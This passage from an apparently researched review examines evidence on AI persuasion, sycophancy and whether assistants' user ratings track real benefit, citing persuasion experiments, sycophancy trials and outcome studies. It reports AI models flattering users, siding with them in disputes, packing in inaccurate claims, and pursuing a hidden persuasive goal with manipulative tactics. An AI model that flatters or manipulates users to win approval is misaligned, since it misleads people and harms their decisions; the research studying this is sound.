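The AI models had an impact of about 13 points. Their lead over coached debaters comes from a statistical model that estimates AI's impact separately in each experiment, while their other leads come from a model that pools all three experiments. With separate estimates, their lead over uncoached debaters is 6.0 points, so coaching narrowed the gap by about two points.

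The debaters chose the policy statements, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for a £1,000 prize. For coaching, 43 of them spent eight more hours with a tool that showed how far each of their conversations had shifted the other person's view and what the AI would have written instead. Their impact rose by only about one point, which could be chance. None of the team's 318 estimates of individual humans' impact exceeded the AI's.

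AI models lost their advantage when the team limited them to about the length and speed of human replies. Elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When the team held the AI to about 55 words and 92 seconds, its impact matched that of the coached debaters, with a difference of 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). Conversations with the slowed AI had as many turns as those with the fast one, so the fast AI's advantage did not come from keeping people talking for more turns.

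Hackenburg and colleagues think the decisive factor is how many checkable claims a persuader can fit into a conversation. The unrestricted AI made about 37 and the slowed one about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in impact. After coaching, the debaters made about 1.6 more claims per conversation, a 54% increase, which implies a total of only four or five. They still did as well as the slowed AI, so something besides the number of claims probably helped them.

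The fourth experiment tested whether AI can change what people do. Participants talked with Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers, then chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity over seven years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 points, or about 7 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 points.

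### How quickly persuasion fades

In September 2026, the team asked its participants the same questions again. For the 2,782 people who answered about policy, five to ten months had passed since their conversations. The AI's impact on them had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, a figure indistinguishable from zero. Participants in the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after their conversation, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave. The team had not registered this follow-up in advance, but the results remained similar when it checked for bias from people who didn't reply.

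*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's immediate persuasive effect remained after one month. If the effect kept shrinking at that rate, almost none would be left after ten months, but the later experiments found that about 14% remained. The two projects used different models and participants, but together they suggest that most of the fading happens early and a small part of the effect lasts.

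The decay gives some support to people who expect users to notice when their satisfaction is unfounded. Users who rate a chat as it ends do so when the assistant's influence is strongest, while someone who answers months later has mostly returned to her earlier view. The decay also strengthens the case for training on delayed ratings. But the effects of a decision can remain after the persuasion fades. Participants who had given away their bonus did not get it back when the effect of the conversation wore off, and the project manager would not get her salaried job back when her confidence returned.

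People also go back to assistants. Suppose each conversation adds an effect of size e, and a share r of it survives until the next one. Just before each new conversation, the accumulated effect settles at

lasting effect = e × r / (1 − r)

With monthly conversations and r = 0.4, roughly the figure for one month, about two-thirds of a single conversation's immediate effect is always present. This assumes that the effects of repeated conversations add up without tiring the listener or reaching a ceiling. These experiments didn't test that assumption, and Hackenburg and colleagues list it as a question for future research.

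### Training, instructions and size

Christiano's argument also requires persuasion to become easier as models become more capable. The *Levers* project tested several ways of making a model more persuasive. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, and the researchers compared the participants' opinions with those of a control group.

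The model's instructions made a considerable difference. When it was told simply to be as persuasive as it could, its impact was about 8.3 points. Telling it to concentrate on facts and evidence raised that to 10.6 points, an increase of 27%. Telling it to appeal to the listener's moral values was less persuasive than the simple instruction. Giving the model personal information about the listener added only 0.4 points on average, although personalized manipulation is one of the most common fears about AI.

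*Post-training*, the training that follows a model's initial learning from huge amounts of text, made an even larger difference, raising persuasiveness by as much as 51%. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far each reply would shift the listener's stated opinion. They then had this model choose among at least 12 replies at every turn, a method called best-of-n sampling. This added 2.3 points for openly available models. A model with only 8 billion parameters went from about 6 points to 9, matching or beating the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger commercial model.

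Using a reward model to choose among replies added only 0.6 points for commercial models that already had extensive post-training. The researchers suggest that these models write more uniform replies, which gives the reward model less variety to choose from. Training a model to imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations produced no significant gain.

To measure the effect of size, the researchers compared 17 models whose initial training differed by more than four orders of magnitude in *compute*, the amount of calculation used. Each tenfold increase in compute went with a rise in impact of 1.59 points (95% interval 1.07 to 2.13):

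change in impact = 1.59 × log₁₀(ratio of compute)

Under the formula, each additional point of persuasion takes about 4.3 times as much compute as the one before. If the trend continued that far, a model trained with 100 times the compute of the largest ones tested would be about 3.2 points more persuasive. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size but with different post-training, differed by 3.5 points. Under the formula, a developer would need about 160 times the compute to get the same gain by making the model larger. The more persuasive version dates from March 2025, a month before the sycophantic update that OpenAI withdrew.

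The evidence that larger models are more persuasive is clearest among models that the researchers post-trained in the same way. A tenfold increase in compute added 1.83 points for these models. Among models that commercial developers had post-trained in their own ways, the estimate was 0.32, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. That interval is too wide to show whether the gains from size had stopped at the frontier or differences in post-training had hidden them.

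*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) found a similar pattern when the listener was a language model, with larger models generally shifting the listener's position further. DeepSeek-R1 moved it by 1.27 points on a seven-point scale over three rounds, compared with 0.42 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The researchers then trained a 3-billion-parameter model by rewarding it for changing the listener's position, and its average shift rose from 0.21 to 0.38. It also improved against two listener models it had not trained on, so it seems to have learned something general about persuading language models, though not necessarily people. The listener models differed greatly in how easily they changed position.

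These results favor the view that training matters more than capability, but they don't fully separate the two. Better post-training is one way developers make models more capable, and outsiders can't tell what OpenAI rewarded when it produced the more persuasive GPT-4o. The experiments do show that a developer can make a model much more persuasive without making it larger, for example by choosing replies for their effect on people's stated opinions.

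The model of divided effort gives a rough idea of how much this matters, assuming that the assistant's yield from persuasion, b, grows in proportion to its measured impact. Suppose the gap starts at 20% of reported satisfaction. Ten times as much compute raises persuasive impact by about 17% from the *Levers* average of 9.4 points, so users end up worse off only if the extra compute improves the assistant's ability to help them by less than about 3%. The newer GPT-4o had about 36% more impact than the older one, which raises that threshold to about 6%. Both thresholds are low, so these gains in persuasion probably wouldn't make users worse off unless the same training also made the assistant less helpful.

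*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) seems at odds with AI's large lead over humans. It combined seven earlier studies comparing AI with human persuaders, which had 17,422 participants and yielded 12 comparisons. AI's average advantage was 0.02 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.09, so the studies gave no clear sign that either was more persuasive.

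Results varied widely around the average, and about three-quarters of that variation reflected real differences between studies rather than chance. The search ended in May 2025, and the models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7. Seven of the 12 comparisons used a single written message rather than a conversation. In *Levers*, conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 were 41% and 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. In a single message, AI also can't use the speed that gave it an advantage over the debaters.

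When Hölbling and colleagues considered the model, the format and the subject together, AI had the advantage in conversation. But there is reason to distrust that analysis, which estimated six quantities from 12 data points and ranked GPT-3 above GPT-4. The newer experiments are much better evidence about current assistants, because people have long exchanges with these assistants and the models have changed. The older experiments are still a useful warning that AI's lead depends on the setting.

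### False claims that people don't notice

If more persuasive models simply gave people more good information, a rise in persuasion would be a benefit. Much of the information in the *Levers* conversations was sound. An AI fact-checker, whose ratings agreed closely with those of professional human fact-checkers, judged 81% of the models' claims accurate. But the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate:

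| Change | Persuasive impact | Accurate share of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model picks the most persuasive reply (open models) | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version instead of August 2024 | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |

Telling the March 2025 GPT-4o to concentrate on facts reduced the accurate share of its claims from 78% to 62%. Combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training would have an estimated impact of 15.9 points, with about 22 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. The average across all the conditions tested was 9.4 points, with 16% of claims inaccurate.

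Being false doesn't seem to have made claims more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The errors seem to be a by-product of packing in many claims. A developer could probably reduce them without making the model less persuasive, but a score based on people's opinions gives no incentive to do so.

By contrast, among models with identical post-training, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. If accuracy is a fair stand-in for helpfulness, these models became better at both helping and persuading as they grew, as in the row of the divided-effort table where the assistant improves at both. This pattern did not hold for frontier models. In one experiment, more than 30% of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, about the same share as for an 8-billion-parameter model, and it was less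 accurate than the much older GPT-3.5.

Participants in the later experiments could hardly tell when a persuader was wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.05 between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and how much participants felt the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with participants feeling they had learned a lot, and about as strongly associated with a change of opinion.

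Feeling that you learned a lot is a form of reported satisfaction, but a false claim provides no matching benefit. These correlations are therefore the closest the persuasion experiments come to measuring satisfaction without real benefit. However, the researchers didn't randomly assign people to true and false claims, so conversations with many false claims may have differed in other ways. The chats were also short and on topics the researchers had set, and users who check their assistant's advice against another source may do better.

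For the market argument, this suggests that people seldom notice false claims at the moment they get advice. People who could not spot a false claim about immigration or housing in a 14-minute chat would have trouble spotting one about the demand for freelancers.

### Persuasion without instructions

In all of these experiments, the AI was told to persuade. Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, tested models without that instruction. They turned 40 Reddit posts about marketing, politics, mental health and everyday explanations into questions, and had five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, discuss them with simulated users. Another model checked the replies for 40 persuasive techniques and found at least one in 7,654 of 7,657, compared with 63% of 372 popular human replies to the same Reddit posts.

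The near-universal figure is less dramatic than it sounds because the most common technique was "logical appeal", found in 69% of the models' replies, and it is difficult to answer a question about marketing or politics without giving reasons. The researchers caution that finding a technique in a reply does not mean the reply would persuade anyone. They did not measure effects on people, and their two expert annotators agreed only moderately, on average, about which techniques were present.

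In conversations about mental health, models used encouragement in 53% of replies, compared with 20% overall, and affirmed and complimented users more often. Qwen3 did this more than the other models, while Claude Sonnet 4 relied more on logic and evidence. Poungpeth and colleagues conclude that developers' training choices shape these patterns. They worry that constant encouragement could validate harmful beliefs, though it could also comfort someone who needs it.

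When the researchers instructed the models to be persuasive, the models presented issues from a chosen angle more often and invited the user to reflect in 4% of replies, compared with about 21% without the instruction. An ordinary assistant therefore leaves more room for doubt than the persuaders in the *Levers* experiments did, and its effect on opinions may well be smaller.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), gave 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India a question about public policy, finance or health. Some of them talked with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of pushing a particular choice. One version of the model was told to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt. Another had no such instruction and was told not to deceive. A comparison group read cards with one-sided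 arguments.

In the policy conversations, manipulative tactics appeared in 30% of replies when the model was told to use them and in 9% when it was not. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's minds. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in people's views, while attempts to cast suspicion on other people were associated with more.

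The model without manipulative instructions still had a covert goal, so it is closer to an assistant given a commercial aim by its developer, such as selling a subscription, than to an ordinary assistant. An assistant trained on ratings isn't instructed to push a particular fund or policy, but training may give it a general tendency to make users approve of its answers. None of these experiments tested how strongly such a tendency influences people.

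### From policy opinions to ratings of one's own life

An AI that moves people's opinions on housing policy by 13 points might move their views of their own lives by much less. People have little direct experience of most policies and rarely suffer for being wrong about them, but they experience their own jobs, health and savings every day.

The results on prior knowledge give this objection some support. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about an issue (the 25th percentile) and 5.4 points among those who knew more (the 75th percentile). If knowledge protects people, they should be hardest to mislead about things they can observe, such as whether they slept well or whether their bank balance has fallen. But the difference is modest, and many of the questions people ask assistants are about the future. The project manager knew how much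 she had in savings but not how long it would take to find clients, and on that point she depended on other people's claims as much as the participants who discussed policy did.

Akbulut and colleagues came closest to testing personal decisions, and their results were mixed. In the finance experiment, participants divided an imaginary $1,000, or a similar sum in local currency, between a safe fund and a risky one, then decided whether to stake a small bonus on their choice. Both versions of the model led more people to reverse their preference than the cards did, and more people to stake money. In the health experiment, participants chose between two fictitious supplements. The version without manipulative instructions strengthened people's existing preferences less often than the cards did, and neither version measurably changed whether people would pay for a trial or consult an adviser.

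The design may explain some of the contrast. The health cards were written as reviews from other users and were unusually effective, and Gemini's safety training may have made its arguments duller on medical subjects. Participants rated the model as less helpful, less enjoyable and more repetitive in the health conversations than in the others. The funds and supplements were invented, so nobody could find out whether the advice was good. The experiments therefore show that an AI can sometimes change people's decisions about their own money, but not what they gain or lose as a result.

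Ratings of a conversation are easier to influence than judgments about one's life, and the persuasion experiments provide direct evidence that AI can influence such ratings. Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants to rate their partner after each chat. The large number of claims that changed people's opinions also improved their ratings of the AI. Slowing the AI to human speed lowered ratings of its arguments, and of how much people felt they had learned, by about 12 points out of 100. Ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell by 6 to 7 points. In the donation experiment, people also rated the AI above the canvassers for empathy and enjoyment.

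The researchers note that people may rate a partner highly because it convinced them. Whether the persuasion or the good opinion came first hardly matters to a company that trains on ratings, because persuasive replies would earn higher scores either way. The higher ratings also did not depend on the claims being true. But participants were paid to discuss a set topic, and someone who asks for help with a spreadsheet may find 294 words of argument tiresome.

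The direction of persuasion also differs. The experimenters assigned each AI a position, often one the participant opposed, and 48% of initial opponents ended up supporting it. An assistant seeking a good rating can usually go along with what the user already wants. The project manager already hoped to hear that her plan was strong, so the assistant only had to leave out the reasons against it. Experiments on changing minds may therefore understate how easily an assistant can win approval. They also can't show how much of that approval the assistant caused, because a user who is already enthusiastic might have rated any polite answer highly.

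These studies measured policy opinions, donations, investments and supplement preferences, and their ratings were of the conversation partner. None measured persuasion about a person's own satisfaction. People judge their life satisfaction from months of experience outside the chat, so their answers would probably be harder to change than a star rating. But an assistant that someone consults every day about her work and relationships could still influence which of those experiences she thinks about when she answers.

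## What assistants do for users' lives, set against how users rate them

Persuasion experiments measure how an assistant changes people's answers, but not whether those people are better off afterward. The few researchers who have measured both mostly use delayed self-reports for the outcome, such as a wellbeing questionnaire a few weeks later.

### People who took the advice

Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, tested the kind of conversation the project manager had. The team, mostly from the UK's AI Security Institute, recruited 2,302 people to represent the British population and had each talk with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Eight groups discussed a personal problem involving health, work or a relationship, and the model's instructions varied slightly between groups. A ninth group talked with the same model about hobbies. Two to three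 weeks later, about 95% of the participants answered questions about their mood, their wellbeing and whether they had acted on anything the model suggested.

Of the people who discussed a problem, 75.6% said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of those who talked about hobbies. People were not much more careful when the stakes were higher, and 62% followed the advice even when they described their problem as very severe. The rate was 65% for career advice and 73% for health advice. In an exploratory analysis, people followed advice more often when the model had flattered them more, though a broader measure of sycophancy had no clear effect.

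The advice did not leave people better off than a chat about hobbies. Luettgau and colleagues combined ten questionnaires into a single wellbeing score. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower than the hobby group, perhaps because hobbies are more pleasant to talk about than problems. By the follow-up the difference was 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.04. Giving the model personal information about the user raised later wellbeing slightly compared with advice that lacked it, but not above that of the hobby group. In every group, roughly 6 to 8% of people had become noticeably worse on short tests for depression or anxiety.

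The team also asked people whether the advice had made them feel better. Those who had followed it answered about one point higher on a five-point scale than those who had not, and their wellbeing had risen more. People who followed tips about their hobbies were also a point ahead, and their wellbeing had risen at least as much. A company that surveyed only its own users would not see this comparison and could take the first result as proof that its advice works. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that people who are ready to make changes may both follow advice and feel better, or that some participants gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

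Neither reported nor real benefit was higher than after a hobby chat, so the trial doesn't show the two moving apart. It does show how a user can change her life on an assistant's advice, feel better and wrongly credit the advice. These findings may carry over only partly to ordinary use, because each person had one conversation and the team filtered out harmful replies, though fewer than 1% of participants would have seen one. Everyone also talked to an AI, so the trial cannot show whether either kind of chat is better than none.

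Many people make decisions as large as the project manager's on an AI's advice. *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* ("It is people who choose the AI that agrees"; Lee, 2026) describes a South Korean government survey of 1,019 people who had used generative AI in the past month. About 44% had used it for mental health or counseling. Of those, 17.8% said they had made a major decision, such as leaving a job or a partner, on its advice. The survey did not track how those decisions turned out.

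### Chatbots that take the user's side

The clearest split between users' ratings and a plausible measure of harm comes from research on arguments with other people. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) first compared 11 AI models with human advisers. On general questions about personal life, the models endorsed what the user had done 47% more often than people did. In 2,000 Reddit posts where people asked whether they had behaved badly and other readers judged that they had, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average.

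The team then ran two experiments. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in such a dispute and read an AI reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with a version of GPT-4o over eight exchanges. The table shows the difference the agreeable version made on scales from 1 to 7.

| Measure | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
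|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologize or make amends | −1.34 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the reply's quality | +0.64 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using the AI again | +0.83 | +0.61 |

People also trusted the agreeable version more, even though it made them less willing to repair a relationship. A developer that trained on these ratings would select the agreeable version.

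The size of the gap depends heavily on which chatbot the agreeable one is compared with. In the live experiment, Cheng and colleagues instructed the comparison chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable." Some people may have rated it lower because it scolded them, in which case the figures overstate how much they would prefer flattery to a balanced answer. The agreeable chatbot was more realistic, since the team found that it endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models did.

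It is also unclear how much harm the reduced willingness to apologize did. Reddit readers had judged the person at fault in the imagined disputes, but nobody outside the conversation judged the real ones, and the team had deliberately asked for ambiguous cases. A participant who was in the right would lose nothing by not apologizing. The experiment also recorded only what people said they were willing to do, not whether they did it.

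In March 2026, *Science* published a larger version of the study, with about 2,400 participants. Stanford (2026) reported that participants called the agreeable and disagreeing AIs objective equally often. Dan Jurafsky, the study's senior author, said that users know models flatter them but don't realize that the flattery is making them "more self-centered, more morally dogmatic." Fortune (2026) wrote that 13% more people would return to the agreeable chatbot, but the 13% in the preprint is a less dramatic finding, a rise in the average answer on a seven-point scale.

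In a study that Lee summarizes, Hall and Hart asked 438 people to discuss a relationship problem with one of three chatbots. One affirmed the user's view, another challenged it, and the third, which had no counterpart in the live experiment, was a popular model with no special instructions. People enjoyed the affirming chatbot more and were more eager to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more, wrote longer replies and explained their thinking in more depth. The popular model had much the same effects as the affirming chatbot.

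Hall and Hart did not check whether anyone made a better decision. Their results are still useful because users would choose the affirming chatbot if asked how much they liked it, but the challenging one if asked how much they had learned. A developer can therefore change which assistant rates higher by asking a different question, without waiting months for outcomes.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports similar evidence. In one experiment, 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, then picked the one they most wanted to continue with. The sycophantic AI won 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say their choice gave the most useful advice. Many of them therefore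 seem to have valued feeling understood more than getting useful advice.

An assistant's agreement can also change how people see themselves. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* describes three experiments on political topics, the first with 1,083 Americans who discussed gun control with GPT-4o. People with an inflated view of themselves may have more trouble noticing later that an assistant gave them bad advice.

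All of these were experiments with paid participants. Sharma and colleagues instead looked at feedback from people who use Anthropic's assistant Claude in daily life. They flagged conversations with the potential to disempower users, for example by distorting their beliefs or leading them to act against their own values. Conversations with moderate or severe potential received a thumbs-up more often than the baseline rate. These were a small share of the total, and the researchers flagged a risk in the text, not observed harm. They also note that some people may want to hand decisions over, which would make their approval sincere and perhaps lasting.

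### Feeling faster and feeling informed

In work and study, researchers can often check an outcome directly. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports a trial by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. In the trial, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on real tasks from their own projects, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The developers expected AI to cut task time by 24%, and afterward they believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI.

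The developers misjudged the effect by about 39% of the time the work would have taken without AI. This gap is probably not all empty satisfaction in the strict sense, since nothing suggests that persuasion by the tools caused it. Prompting and waiting may feel shorter than writing code by hand, and a developer who finds the work easier gains something even if she finishes later.

The slowdown is a poor guide to current tools. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-written software, reports that METR's follow-up in February 2026 found a much weaker effect among newly recruited developers. METR warned of selection effects and called the results "very weak evidence". Developers who now rely on AI, who may be the ones it helps most, may refuse to join a trial that makes them work without it on some tasks. The follow-up therefore does not settle whether today's tools speed developers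 up, or whether developers have become better at judging the effect.

Gains for one person can also create problems for others. The review describes data from Faros AI, a company that monitors software teams, whose records covered 22,000 developers on 4,000 teams by May 2026. Individual gains had persisted, but the time colleagues spent reviewing code, the number of bugs per developer and the number of failures per code change had all grown several times faster. These records lack a randomized comparison, but they suggest that a developer's sincere approval of her assistant can fail to reflect much of its effect.

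AI can also make people more confident than their answers justify. *Research finds AI users scarily willing to surrender their cognition to LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment in which people answered questions with or without an AI that was wrong half the time. People with the AI did much better than those without it when it was right and much worse when it was wrong, yet they scored 11.7% higher on a measure of confidence in their answers. In a related experiment, small payments and immediate feedback made people 19 percentage points more likely to overrule a faulty AI, but people who take career advice get no such immediate feedback.

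Bastani and colleagues (2025) found a similar split between feeling and learning in an experiment with nearly a thousand Turkish high school students. Students who practiced mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chat interface solved 48% more of the practice problems correctly than students without AI. On a later exam without AI, they scored 17% lower than students who had never had access, but they did not think they had learned less. Other students used the same model with instructions to give teacher-designed hints instead of answers. They did 127% better in practice than students without AI, and the harm to their exam scores largely disappeared.

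Both groups of students used the same underlying model, so the difference in their exam scores came from how the designers set it up. This supports the view that design choices can matter more than capability. But even the better design did not raise exam scores above those of students without AI, despite much larger gains during practice.

In medicine, an AI assistant can identify a problem correctly on its own and still not help users do so. Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford gave 1,298 people in Britain written descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and how urgently to seek care. When the researchers gave the full descriptions to the AI models alone, the models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. People who used the same models did so in fewer than 35% of cases, no better than a control group that used its usual sources, such as a search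 engine.

Bean and colleagues traced the loss to the conversations. People left out symptoms the model needed, and they often left the right condition out of their final answer even when the model had mentioned it. A model with more medical knowledge would not have fixed either problem, though one that asked better questions might have helped.

### Trials in which users gained

The strongest evidence of benefit comes from systems built for one purpose. In 2025, Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth College published a trial of Therabot, a chatbot trained for mental health treatment. They gave 106 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder access for four weeks, and put 104 others on a waiting list. Among people with depression, scores on a 27-point depression scale fell by 6.1 points in the Therabot group and 2.6 in the waiting-list group. Four weeks after the treatment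 period, they had fallen by 7.9 and 4.2 points. Users rated their bond with the chatbot about as highly as patients rate their bond with human therapists, so high ratings accompanied better outcomes in this trial.

Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, tested Flourish, an app that offers short wellbeing exercises through generative AI, on people who were not patients. According to Marginal Revolution's *An RCT on AI and mental health* (2025), which draws on the paper's summary, 486 undergraduates at three American institutions were randomly assigned to receive the app or wait for it during a six-week study in late 2024. The app's users reported better wellbeing. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes Flourish and sit on its board, and a third advises it and owns shares. Colleagues without such ties recruited the students and collected the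 data.

A waiting list is a weak control because participants know whether they got the app, and those who did know they are supposed to feel better. The hobby chat that Luettgau and colleagues used is a harder test because it gives the control group the attention and novelty of talking to an AI. Mood rose after the hobby chat, and that rise might have looked like a treatment effect if they had compared GPT-4o with a waiting list. Therabot's gains were large and lasted beyond the treatment, so attention alone probably doesn't explain them, but the trial could not separate the effect of the therapy from the effect of attention.

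Students' ratings and results can rise together within a single lesson. In a 2025 study, Kestin and colleagues had 194 physics students at Harvard learn one topic in a well-run class and another at home with an AI tutor, which the team had built around good teaching practice and worked solutions. Students learned more than twice as much with the tutor, in less time, and said they felt more engaged and motivated. The test came right after the lesson, so it does not show how much they remembered at the end of the year.

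In these successes, the designers chose an outcome in advance, such as fewer symptoms or a better test score, and built the system to achieve it. A general assistant usually has no single outcome to target because it answers questions about subjects as different as spreadsheets, breakups and rashes. That makes it tempting to use ratings instead.

### Repeated use and users' view of themselves

Most of these studies used one conversation or one short course. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, followed people for longer to see whether an assistant with information about its user affects them differently. In the study, 992 people completed five daily conversations of 15 to 20 minutes about their relationships. One group's model had a memory of earlier conversations, another's received a summary of a survey the person had filled in, and a third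 group's had no information about them.

After five days, users with and without personalization did not differ in *self-efficacy*, their confidence that they could handle what came up, or in how much they regretted their decisions or the information they had shared. Because every group used an AI, the study can't show whether five days of advice changed self-efficacy for everyone.

The users' opinion of the chatbot did change. With each session, people in all groups rated it about 0.14 points higher on usefulness and competence, and felt closer to it. They also became more willing to take its advice, but they did not rate its replies as more appropriate at the end than at the start. In the group without personalization, the model stayed the same and started afresh each day, so these ratings rose even though the product had not improved. Some of the rise may come from people learning to use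 the chatbot better, and some from familiarity. A company that compared long-standing users with new ones could mistake either effect for an improvement in the assistant.

After five days, people in the group without personalization and the group whose model remembered them had also become less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. People in the survey group had not, possibly because a model that recites survey facts feels more like a machine. By the end, participants in general were more comfortable asking a chatbot than asking any of these people. A user who stops asking her friends loses one way she might learn that the assistant is wrong.

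*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service on which people talk with invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained use for companionship predicted lower wellbeing, and users' reduced contact with other people accounted for the link. Participants chose whether to use a companion, so some may have turned to one because their lives were getting lonelier. Almost two-thirds of the original group did not return for the second survey, though the researchers corrected for this statistically.

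### Comparing the cost of ratings and outcomes

The argument that capability widens the gap depends on it being easier to raise users' ratings than to improve their lives. These studies allow a rough comparison of the two.

| Study | Time with the assistant | Change in what users reported | Change in outcome | Last measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luettgau and colleagues | One 20-minute chat | Advice valued no more than a hobby chat | Wellbeing no different from a hobby chat | 2–3 weeks |
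| Cheng and colleagues, own conflict | One chat of eight exchanges | Quality +0.46 and reuse +0.61, out of 7 | Willingness to make amends −0.49, out of 7 | Same session |
| METR's developers | Real tasks, early-2025 tools | Believed they took 20% less time | Took 19% more time | End of trial |
| Harvard physics tutor | One lesson | More engaged and motivated | Learned over twice as much as in class | Same lesson |
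| Therabot | Over six hours in four weeks | Bond similar to that with a therapist | Depression fell 3.5 points more than on a waiting list, out of 27 | 8 weeks |

The scales in most rows cannot be compared with one another. Nobody knows how many points of perceived quality equal one point on a depression scale, and the studies used different comparison conditions (a hobby chat, a disapproving chatbot, a class or nothing). Only the developers' trial measured believed and actual results in the same unit.

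Within a single study, one can at least compare changes with how much people's answers normally vary. If the 800 people in the live experiment of Cheng and colleagues split evenly between the two chatbots, then

standard deviation ≈ (width of the 95% interval / 3.92) / √(2/400)

The standard deviations work out to about 1.4 points for quality ratings, 1.9 for willingness to make amends and 1.6 for users' belief that they were in the right. One agreeable chat raised quality ratings by about 0.33 standard deviations, lowered willingness to make amends by 0.26 and raised users' belief that they were in the right by 0.63. The effect on that belief was about twice the effect on the ratings, so someone who looked only at the ratings would underestimate how much the chat had affected users.

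One chat was enough to change users' ratings, while Therabot's users became clearly less depressed after more than six hours of use. This fits the premise that reported gains are easier to produce than real ones, but the physics lesson doesn't. A lesson can teach something in an hour and a test can confirm it the same day, so real gains came as quickly as reported ones. The premise holds better for problems such as depression or a career change.

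In the persuasion experiments, most of an AI's effect on opinions faded within months, and the small difference in mood that Luettgau and colleagues found right after the chat was gone within three weeks. But Therabot's advantage remained a month after treatment ended. No study here asked users to rate the same agreeable conversation again months later, so it's unclear how long inflated ratings last.

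### Whether newer models raise outcomes as fast as ratings

No trial described here measured the same ratings and outcomes across several generations of models. The evidence on outcomes is also old for this field. Luettgau and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o from May 2024, and METR measured its slowdown with tools from early 2025.

More capable assistants have not always received higher ratings. *When AI Gives Advice* (2025) reports two studies in which 210 experts compared AI advice on wellbeing with the most popular replies on Reddit. They ranked the AI's advice higher overall and were more willing to seek advice from it again. But GPT-4o scored better than its successor, GPT-5, on every measure except sycophancy. GPT-5 was more capable and flattered less, so its lower ratings suggest that the developer's choices affected ratings more than the extra capability did. The experts judged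 single replies and did not track what happened to people who followed the advice, so GPT-5's advice may have been worse, or it may have been better but less pleasant to read.

Developers can also quickly change the behavior that affects ratings. In a study Lee describes, researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology tested eight models in 1,280 conversations with simulated users who held delusions. An instruction not to reinforce a belief just to please the user cut the replies that affirmed the delusion by 73.8%. The researchers did not test real patients or show that the instruction prevents harm. Hall and Hart's results suggest that users would like such an assistant less, so its ratings may fall even if its users do better.

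Capability has risen most visibly in coding, and users' reports have kept pace. *Vibe Coding* notes that an internal Anthropic study found a large self-assessed gain and more finished code changes per engineer per day, but points out that counting code changes measures the volume of output, which isn't the same as productivity. Data from Faros AI suggest that as output grew, the work of checking and repairing it grew faster.

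In the model of divided effort, users remain better off as long as the assistant's ability to help them keeps up with its ability to persuade them. The medical experiment shows why scores on knowledge tests can't be used to tell whether it does. Each new AI model may be better at identifying what is wrong with a patient, but the patient benefits only if she describes the right symptoms and recognizes the right answer.

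## Whether users and markets have detected the difference

The argument from users and markets depends on people noticing that an assistant has flattered or misled them, and then acting on it. The trials of advice and learning could hardly test this, because participants used whatever assistant the researchers gave them and had no subscription to cancel. Products in everyday use provide rougher evidence. ChatGPT's users protested twice in 2025, once because it had become too agreeable and once because OpenAI had removed a warmer model.

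### An update that users caught within days

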